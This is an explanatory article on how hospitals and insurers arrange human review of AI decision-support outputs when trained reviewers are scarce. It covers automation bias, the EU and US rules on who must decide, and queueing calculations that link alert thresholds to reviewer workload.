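# Human review of AI decision support when trained reviewers are scarce

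## Why AI outputs wait for a trained reviewer

Clinical decision support is software that gives health workers alerts, predictions, drafts or recommendations about individual patients. A hospital in Leeds was already running a program for diagnosing abdominal pain in 1971. Early systems applied rules written by people, while many newer ones learn from records and images, or write prose. Usually, a qualified person must approve, change or reject the software's advice before it takes effect, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in diagnostic imaging, treatment advice and patient monitoring, where staff sort and confirm automated warnings. The alternative is autonomous use, in which the software's answer takes effect without anyone checking the case.

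An output is anything an AI decision support system produces for a person to judge, and the reviewer is the person who must judge it first. Three kinds of output are common. An alert warns that a patient may need attention. A draft is text for someone to correct and send, such as a reply to a patient's message. A recommendation proposes a decision, such as a diagnosis, a dose or a recall for further scans. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians as moving from making the decision to being the "final filter" for what the software has made.

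Some AI outputs take more work to check than others. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors working with AI, Sánchez (2026) argues that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram with little effort, by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case may take nearly as much thought as reaching one unaided.

### One alert, from score to action

Suppose a hospital program estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, once an hour. At 02:00 a nurse enters a patient's temperature and blood pressure. The program combines them with the latest blood results and computes a score of 0.34. This is above the hospital's alert threshold of 0.30, so a warning appears on the ward's screen within seconds. The nurse is with another patient and doesn't open the warning until 02:25. She could dismiss it, which means closing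 it without acting on it, but she goes to the bedside and finds the patient drowsy and breathing fast. She calls the doctor on duty, who is busy in the emergency department and arrives at 02:50. He examines the patient, agrees that sepsis is likely and orders antibiotics. (If the software had recommended antibiotics and he had chosen a different treatment, that would have been an override.) The patient gets the first dose at 03:10.

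The software used only a few seconds of those seventy minutes. The rest was spent waiting for someone to see the alert, and then for someone with the knowledge and authority to judge it. A faster model would not shorten either wait. The hospital can change how many such alerts the staff receive, which depends heavily on the threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis.

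| Threshold | Alerts | True alerts | False alerts | Cases missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/200 = 20% |
| High | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25/50 = 50% | 25/50 = 50% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 15 more patients and creates 150 more alerts, so the staff make ten extra checks for each extra patient found. With a given model, the hospital can only trade missed patients for false alerts, or the reverse. Alerts are also less likely to be correct when the disease is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the low threshold would still catch 8 of them, but the number of false alerts would hardly fall, and the positive predictive value would drop to just under 5%.

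Real systems can perform worse than the figures in the table. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning that it missed two thirds of the cases and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Staff had not recognised how poor it was because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time, and sensitivity can't be worked out from individual cases.

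### Time and knowledge run short separately

Reviewers have little time, and checking an output takes them away from other work. They may also lack domain literacy, meaning enough knowledge of the field to tell whether an output is right. A person who cannot read a mammogram cannot check an AI's reading of one, even if she has the time. AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, is not a substitute for domain literacy.

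A manager who treats a shortage of reviewing time and a shortage of expertise as one problem can relieve the first and worsen the second. If a department has two senior radiologists who can each spend two hours a day checking AI outputs, at five minutes an output, they can check 48 a day. Adding six trainees with the same hours and pace raises that to 192 and may well clear the queue, but trainees then do three quarters of the checking. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment with an invented AI, suggests that this could let more errors through, since bad advice about ear infections misled medical students most and doctors with eleven or more years of practice least. The department could instead reserve every output for the two seniors. Each check would then be as good as the department can make it, but three quarters of those 192 outputs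 would wait until another day or get no more than a glance.

### Accepting too much and dismissing too much

Reviewers can rely on AI outputs too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many unhelpful ones. A nurse who has learned that seven in eight warnings are false alarms may understandably ignore the next one, but about one in eight of the warnings she ignores will be for a sick patient.

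In one shift, the same person may approve a fluent draft unread and then close an alert unread. The rate at which staff agree with an AI is therefore hard to interpret by itself. High agreement can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking, and low agreement is just as ambiguous. Telling staff to be more sceptical may also move them from trusting the AI too much towards dismissing it too readily. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review from a single specialty, describes excessive trust and undue rejection as the core risks when clinicians work with AI, and expresses doubt that clinicians' oversight alone can cope with many complex outputs.

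According to AHRQ, hospitals often introduce these tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, but some of that relief may come from clinicians checking the outputs less carefully.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how pilots used these checklists in a simulated engine emergency. According to later accounts, the electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and about 75% of those using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

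*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) defined automation bias as errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These include omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person wrongly follows an automated directive. The paper listed medical diagnostics among the fields that were becoming automated, as cockpits had. It also reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

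In a laboratory study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one of the aided students never did. Blind faith in the aid can't explain the result, because the students underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%.

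Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, systematically reviewed research on the bias in clinical decision support. They reported that most studies found better overall performance with the software, but often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. Specialists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, had linked the bias to operators doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, so a doctor with nothing else to do can still be affected. The bias can also harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and some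 patients received unnecessary drugs.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential account of why people supervise machines poorly, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates all of this work. It discusses operators of industrial plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are the easy ones, and leave the hard ones to the operator.

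Meanwhile, operators lose the skills they need to take over. Manual skill decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing what follows, and they recall best what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary day. Bainbridge also noticed that this loss could stay hidden at first, because former manual operators were running the first automated plants with skills their successors would never have the chance to acquire.

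Merely watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

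Direct medical evidence for the loss of skill is limited. Sánchez found one study, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) 28.4% of the time in the three months before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no randomised comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

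Hospital review also differs from control room work. A plant operator may watch a steady process for hours, whereas a hospital reviewer often faces a stream of outputs and gets plenty of practice at judging them. Bainbridge wrote that operators who handle frequent alarms stay experienced, and that the most successful systems may need the most training because they seldom need a person. In a hospital, a better model with fewer false alerts should reduce alert fatigue but give staff less practice for the cases where it fails. She suggested a period of manual work in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also cited an experiment in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer only added to their workload.

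### Two standards for judging review

Whether review succeeds depends on what it is compared with. Under the AI-alone standard, which is stricter, review succeeds if the person with the AI does better than the AI alone. Under the human-alone standard, it succeeds if the person with the AI does no worse than the person without it. Both standards depend on how many cases the person and the AI get right together. That number equals the cases the AI gets right alone, plus the AI errors the reviewer corrects, minus the right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

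In a hypothetical hospital, doctors alone get 800 of 1,000 cases right and the AI alone gets 900. When the doctors review the AI's output, they correct 40 of its 100 errors but overturn 90 of its right answers, leaving 850 cases right. That is better than the doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. In a second hospital, the doctors alone get 900 right and the AI alone gets 700. The doctors correct 200 of the AI's 300 errors and overturn 50 of its right answers, so the total is again 850. Review greatly improves on the AI's results, but patients would have been better off without the AI, because the doctors alone would have got 50 more cases right.

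The first pattern appeared in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases and gave some of the doctors access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used six cases and no live patients, so it does not show that hospitals should let the model decide. But it counts against the broad claim by Olawade and colleagues that people and AI together do better than either alone. Their review summarises studies by theme and does not pool their results.

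In Skitka's flight experiment, students with an aid did about as well as the aid would have done alone. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students, so the aid clearly helped. But the aid was right on 88 events, and a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. The published averages imply that students responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events the aid got wrong, and incorrectly to 4.97 of the events it got right. Their net gain over the aid was about two thirds of an event, well within the variation between students.

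The AI-alone standard also gets harder to meet as models improve. If an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer can correct at most 10 errors, but one who wrongly overturns only 2% of the AI's right answers introduces about 20. Where the rules require a person to decide, the AI cannot be used alone, and a hospital should at least be able to show that it meets the human-alone standard. Where the stated purpose of review is to catch the AI's mistakes, the AI-alone standard applies. Both standards need to weight errors by harm before anyone relies on them, because a reviewer who prevents ten deaths but causes twenty needless blood tests greatly benefits patients while lowering the number of right answers.

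## Establishing which decisions need a qualified person

Before arranging any review, a designer needs to know which decisions the law reserves for a qualified person. Few laws reserve decisions directly. EU law requires that someone be able to oversee a high-risk AI system. Whether US device law covers decision-support software depends partly on whether a health professional could check the basis of its advice. Some US states forbid health insurers to deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary unless a clinician has made the decision. Of these rules, only the state insurance laws generally require a person to decide before an output takes effect.

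### The EU's duties for suppliers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in a medical device if an independent body must assess the device before sale. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital is usually a deployer.

The current rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong, and interpret its outputs correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

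This wording does not require anyone to approve each output. A hospital could plausibly comply by having nurses respond to its sepsis program's alerts while a trained doctor monitors the program and has the power to switch it off. Article 14 requires case-by-case confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Deployers of those systems may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work.

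The duty about automation bias is also modest, because people who know that an aid can fail may still follow it, as the students in Skitka's study did.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A person may have only some of these. A trainee may recognise a wrong dose but lack the authority to overrule it, and a senior pharmacist may have the authority but no time to check. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health. It can largely decide for itself how to organise its staff.

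Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in medical devices and most other regulated products. They begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* include employment and access to essential services. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, lawmakers rejected a proposal in the final compromise to move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

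Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to some systems even after August 2028. For example, a sepsis program used at a private hospital will stay exempt if a company puts it on the market in 2027 and never significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14 but not Article 26, where product law already gives equal protection. Device makers may therefore end up with lighter oversight duties while hospitals still have to find a competent person.

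A related duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but since July they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even a demanding version of this duty would not give staff knowledge of the field in which the AI is used.

### The US test for escaping device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of its reach. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the test, which has four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

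1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

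A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, however clear its explanations are. Software that meets the first three criteria must still meet the fourth. For this, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data and methods behind the software, and the results of validation studies. The software should also show what is known about the particular patient and what is missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure shows the doctor how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline and whether any expected information is missing from the record.

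Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason, which it says increases when people must act quickly. Software that fails the criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require the maker to submit it for assessment before sale. It is sensible for the regulator to examine software most closely when the reviewer has the least time to do so.

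The test is weak in how it treats everything else, because it concerns what the maker intends and does not require anyone to carry out a review. In the kidney example, the FDA assumes a professional with "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines, but a hospital that buys the program need not provide the time. The professional also need not be an expert in kidney disease, since the agency's definition covers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists.

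The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency kept the same legal framework. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, which allows a list of options but not a specific directive. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes the test. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a device on which the FDA will focus.

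This makes the reviewer's judgment more important. A doctor has to choose from a list, but she can accept a single answer without considering another. In these cases, the FDA will also not have assessed the software beforehand.

According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, and it now discusses urgency under the fourth. An urgent alert will usually still fail, but the stated reason is now that the reviewer lacks time.

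### Refusals that only a clinician may make

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that most of this was already law. SB 1120 added limits on software. An insurer's algorithm may not itself deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the software may not base its own determination solely on group data.

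These duties apply to insurers and the entities they contract with, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), so an insurer can't avoid them by hiring another company. Breaches may bring civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024), which also calls the law "both prescriptive and vague". Federal guidance from February 2024 is similar but looser for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. Those plans may use AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as human professionals are involved in judging medical necessity.

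Arizona's HB 2175, enacted in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software. California instead requires competence in the clinical issues of the case, so reviewing a cancer treatment may require someone who knows cancer. An insurer with thousands of denials and few medical directors will find it hard to give each one the independent judgement that Arizona requires.

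### What the rules leave open

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A doctor who decides 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has at most two minutes for each. The California and Arizona laws don't specify whether two minutes is enough to consider a patient's history, and some insurers' doctors have signed refusals far faster.

There is a reasonable case for not setting a minimum review time in law. A marked mammogram is much quicker to check than a complicated diagnosis, so a single minimum would be too long for the first or too short for the second. But that doesn't explain why the laws require no proof that reviewers catch errors. A regulator could require an insurer or hospital to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers detect, however long they take. The closest the FDA comes to this is saying that developers "may need to perform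 usability testing" in some cases, which would test the product with sample users rather than the staff of a busy ward.

Organisations can therefore accept weak evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams asked to document human oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisational chart. A chart gives the overseer's name and rank, but an auditor also needs to know her hours, how many outputs she receives, and how many of a known set of errors she found.

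### Whether compulsory review protects anyone

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably tell one from the other. Green argued that the policies can do harm because they reassure the public with a safeguard that does not work, which lets agencies adopt flawed tools. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

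Green's argument depends on the claim that reviewers fail, but the medical evidence is more mixed, as the review by Goddard and colleagues showed. He was also writing about government, where the official who checks a risk score may lack training comparable to a radiologist's. But his worry closely fits the FDA's test, because a company can avoid device regulation partly on the grounds that a professional is able to check its software's advice. The assumed reviewer is then a legal reason for examining the software less. If that reviewer is too busy to look, the patient is protected by neither device regulation nor professional review.

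In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She argued that blaming the pilots obscured how automation had shaped the situation they faced. A hospital reviewer is exposed to the same kind of blame. If a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alert after dozens of false ones, the record will show her name beside the dismissal, but probably not who set the alert threshold.

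The best reply is that a named, competent decision-maker gives the affected person someone to contest the decision with. A patient can't argue with a score, but her doctor can telephone the physician who refused the treatment, explain what the file left out, and ask him to change his mind. California law supports this by requiring that written refusals sent to the treating doctor include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This is a good reason to reserve refusals for clinicians even if software makes fewer mistakes, but only if the physician knows the case and has the power to reverse the decision. Someone who signed 240 refusals that day may be unable to explain any of them. The reply is also much weaker for a sepsis alert, because a patient harmed by a wrong dismissal may never learn that there was an alert.

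### Classifying three outputs

The table applies these rules to a sepsis alert, a draft reply to a patient's message and an insurer's refusal to pay. The entries are starting points, because small changes in how an output is used can change which rule applies.

| Output | Who may act on it | US rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | A nurse may examine the patient; a doctor or other authorised prescriber orders antibiotics | Licensing law governs who prescribes; the software is probably a device, because the decision is urgent | Articles 14 and 26 from August 2028, if the software is a high-risk device and no exemption applies |
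| Draft reply with medical advice | A professional qualified to give that advice, who corrects and sends it | Outside device regulation if the software meets all four FDA criteria | Articles 14 and 26 only if the software is high-risk |
| Refusal for lack of medical necessity | California: a licensed clinician competent in the issues; Arizona: the medical director | SB 1120 or HB 2175 | Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027, if the system falls within a listed field |

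The FDA can apply its new leniency to software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it treats the same software as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert that calls for someone at the bedside within the hour is closer to the second case. However, device status puts duties on the maker and does not determine which member of the hospital's staff must answer the alert at 02:00.

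Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients is a device, so the four criteria no longer exempt the drafting program if the hospital lets it send advice without a clinician. Urgency also matters, because there is time to check the basis of a draft about a knee that has ached for months, but not of one about chest pain. A receptionist can send a reply that only confirms an appointment, because it contains no medical advice.

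An insurer needs a clinician for only some decisions. California's limits on software apply to denying, delaying and modifying care, and elsewhere the statute refers to "health plan personnel" approving requests. An insurer could therefore plausibly let software approve straightforward requests and send the rest to clinicians. Neither state requires a clinician to decide on refusals that have nothing to do with medicine, such as one made because the patient's policy had lapsed.

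## Calculating how many outputs the reviewers can handle

The law does not cap the number of outputs a reviewer may receive, so a hospital has to set its own limit, ideally before it switches the system on. The calculation starts from the arrival rate, which is the number of outputs that come in over a given time, and the review time, which is how many minutes a reviewer spends on each. The review time should include opening the record, walking to the bedside and writing a note. Together they give the utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that the outputs take up:

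utilisation = outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ reviewer minutes available per day

If reviewing the outputs takes more than 100% of the reviewer's available time, the backlog grows every day. Even if it takes less on average, outputs may still wait for hours because alerts come irregularly. None may arrive in one hour and eight in the next, and the reviewer cannot save the idle hour for the busy one.

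### The queue formula

For a single reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is:

mean wait = minutes per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) derives this result for a radiologist reading scans. If utilisation is u, the chance that the reviewer has exactly n outputs waiting or under review is uⁿ × (1 − u). The average number is u ÷ (1 − u). On average, a new output has that many ahead of it, and each takes one review time, which gives the formula. The average number ahead is one at 50% utilisation, four at 80% and nine at 90%.

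The formula assumes that outputs arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the reviewer takes them in order of arrival and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The mean wait would be half as long if every review took the same time, and longer if alerts came in bursts, as they may when the morning's blood results arrive together. A hospital can get a better estimate by running the software silently for a few weeks, recording when its alerts would have appeared, and simulating the queue from those times.

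### 500 inpatients and one reviewer

Suppose a hospital has 500 inpatients, of whom 25 deteriorate each day. One reviewer with no other work is on duty at all times, and each review takes 12 minutes, so the 1,440 minutes in a day are enough for 120 reviews. The hospital can choose among three alert thresholds. In the table, a patient counts as reached in time if the review starts within an hour of the alert.

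| Alerts a day | Deteriorating patients found | Utilisation | Mean wait | Reviews starting within an hour | Patients found and reached in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 of 25 | 50% | 12 minutes | 96% | 14 |
| 100 | 19 of 25 | 83% | 60 minutes | 64% | 12 |
| 115 | 20 of 25 | 96% | 276 minutes | 22% | 4 |

At 100 alerts a day, reviews take 100 × 12 = 1,200 of the 1,440 minutes, or five sixths. The reviewer is free for the remaining sixth, so the mean wait is 12 × (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 60 minutes. At 115 alerts, reviews take 1,380 minutes and leave 60 free. The ratio of busy to free time is then 23 to 1, so the mean wait is 12 × 23 = 276 minutes.

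The last two columns need one more formula. Under the same assumptions, the share of outputs that wait longer than t minutes is:

utilisation × e^(−(1 − utilisation) × t ÷ minutes per review)

With 100 alerts, the share that wait more than an hour is 0.833 × e^(−0.833), or about 36%. The reviewer starts the other 64% in time, which would include about 12 of the 19 patients found. This assumes true and false alerts are equally likely to wait, which is reasonable if the reviewer can't tell them apart until she looks.

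Going from 100 alerts to 115 finds one more deteriorating patient, but about eight fewer get a review within the hour. A report on the model's accuracy alone would still make the most sensitive setting look best, because it finds 80% of deteriorating patients and the least sensitive finds 60%. If reviews at the most sensitive setting took 13 minutes instead of 12, the work would exceed the reviewer's day and the backlog would grow by about four alerts every day. Even with 12-minute reviews, a short pilot might not reveal the delays, because the reviewer is so close to capacity that the queue can take weeks to reach its average length.

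The example also uses optimistic figures for the software's performance. At one threshold, the model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) caught 26.6% of deterioration events, with about three false alerts for every true one. The invented system's 60-alert setting has the same proportion of false alerts but catches 60% of the patients. A hospital using a model like the real one would find far fewer patients for the same reviewing effort.

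### Setting a limit on alerts

A hospital can also run the calculation backwards, from the longest wait it will accept to the number of alerts it can allow. The highest utilisation that keeps the mean wait within a target is:

target wait ÷ (target wait + minutes per review)

For a target of 30 minutes and reviews of 12 minutes, this is 30 ÷ 42, or 71%, which allows 85 alerts a day. But a target for the average wait still allows some long waits. For urgent alerts, it is safer to specify the share of reviews that must start within a given time. To start nine in ten within an hour, the hospital in the example can allow only 75 alerts a day, at a utilisation of about 63%. The reviewer then has no alert to check for more than a third of her shift. This spare time keeps the queue short, so any extra work she is given should be easy to interrupt.

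Staff may also want a limit on false alerts. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) compares models only at thresholds that respect both a maximum number of alerts and a minimum positive predictive value. It cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, whose greatest concern about early warning systems was false alarms. Their median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be true. All three settings in the example would fall short, since 25%, 19% and 17% of their alerts are true. With 25 deteriorating patients a day, even a system that found every one could give no more than 87 alerts a day within that limit. But the survey recorded only what doctors wanted. In practice, they might keep responding to a less accurate system or stop responding to a more accurate one.

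A more accurate model can't always make up for limited review capacity. If the reviewer could check only 20 alerts a day, a perfect model would still leave five of the 25 patients without a review.

### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

A limit rules out some thresholds, but the hospital still has to choose among the rest. One common method is to calculate net benefit, which is the number of true cases found minus a penalty for each false alert. The penalty depends on how many false alerts the hospital would accept to find one more patient. If it would accept 19, the penalty is 1/19. The 60-alert setting finds 15 patients and produces 45 false alerts, so its net benefit is 15 − 45/19 = 12.6 patients a day. The net benefit is 14.7 for the 100-alert setting and 15.0 for the 115-alert setting, so the most sensitive setting looks best.

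That ranking assumes the hospital can act on every alert in time. If only patients reached within an hour count, the scores become 12.0, 7.9 and −0.6. The busiest setting now does slightly more harm than good, because it still produces 95 false alerts a day but helps only about four patients in time.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give formulae for realised net benefit, the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. In their example, a hypothetical model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. A fourth correct recommendation adds no benefit because there is no bed for the patient. Allowing for the shortage changed the best strategy for allocating beds in this example, and they point out that a hospital can do this calculation before the model affects anyone's care.

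*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for people who ignore alerts and people who seek help without one. In its example, each of 100 people requests a service with a probability of 10%, or 60% if an algorithm flags them. Flagging the 40 people with the highest scores produces 24 requests from them and 6 from everyone else. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should flag 60 people instead. If it has only ten places and fills them at random from those who ask, people with little need take places from people with more, and the best choice is to flag 30.

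Leaving places empty reduces the total need met far more than flagging too many people does in the example, which assumes that need is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the algorithm ranks people perfectly. With 40 places, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the total need met from 21 to 26. With ten places, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. But the model has no queue, so people who don't get a place go without. That suits a clinic with a fixed number of appointments. It suits sepsis alerts less well, because a false alert can delay the reviewer's response to every alert behind it.

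Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation based on sepsis data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Commonly used thresholds served up to 40% fewer true cases than the best threshold. A model's AUC is the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. When each model used its own best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more true cases than one with an AUC of 0.826. This can happen because AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that a hospital with few staff would never use. Both percentages are the largest differences in a simulation, so a hospital should not expect gains of that size.

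A larger difference in accuracy is more likely to help. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models, with AUCs of 0.854 and 0.728, that predict which patients will return to hospital. A health worker saw about the same number of patients using either model, but the better one identified many more of those who would return. In *Beyond predictive metrics*, an account of the same work, the health worker sees the two patients with the highest scores each day. This rule keeps the workload within capacity without a fixed threshold. It works when patients can wait for the next day's list, so it is unsuitable for sepsis.

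### More staff, faster review and shared queues

A second reviewer has a dramatic effect on a nearly full queue. When two reviewers share one queue and u is the utilisation of the pair, the formula becomes:

mean wait = minutes per review × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

At 115 alerts a day, a second reviewer halves utilisation to 48% and cuts the mean wait from 276 minutes to under 4. Almost all of the 20 patients found would be reviewed within an hour. But keeping one more post filled all week takes 168 staff hours, or more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. Where trained reviewers are scarce, the hospital may be unable to hire that many at any salary.

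Faster review can also help a lot. If the original reviewer took 9 minutes per alert instead of 12, the mean wait at 115 alerts would fall to 23 minutes, and she would reach about 18 of the 20 patients in time. A screen that gathers the relevant test results in one place could save those three minutes without harm. But if she saves them by looking less carefully and wrongly dismisses one true alert in five, only about 14 patients would benefit. That is no better than careful review at the 60-alert setting, though she would be reviewing nearly twice as many alerts.

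Pooling reviewers shortens waits without extra staff or faster work. Suppose two hospitals each have one reviewer and 100 alerts a day, with a mean wait of an hour. If they combine their alerts into one queue and the next free reviewer takes the next alert, the mean wait falls to 27 minutes. Within an hour, the reviewers would reach about 33 of the 38 patients found, instead of 24. Waits fall because one reviewer is no longer idle while the other has a queue. Pooling depends on both reviewers knowing enough to judge either hospital's alerts, and on someone being close enough to act on the decision.

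### Reviewing the most urgent outputs first

Priority ordering shortens the wait for some outputs by lengthening it for others. At 115 alerts a day, the reviewer could give the 60 highest-scoring alerts priority over the other 55, while always finishing a review she has started. The first group would wait 23 minutes on average, and the second more than nine hours. The average over all alerts would still be 276 minutes. About 14 of the 15 deteriorating patients in the first group would get a timely review, but probably no more than one of the five in the second. The hospital would review almost twice as many alerts as at the 60-alert setting but reach about the same number of patients in time.

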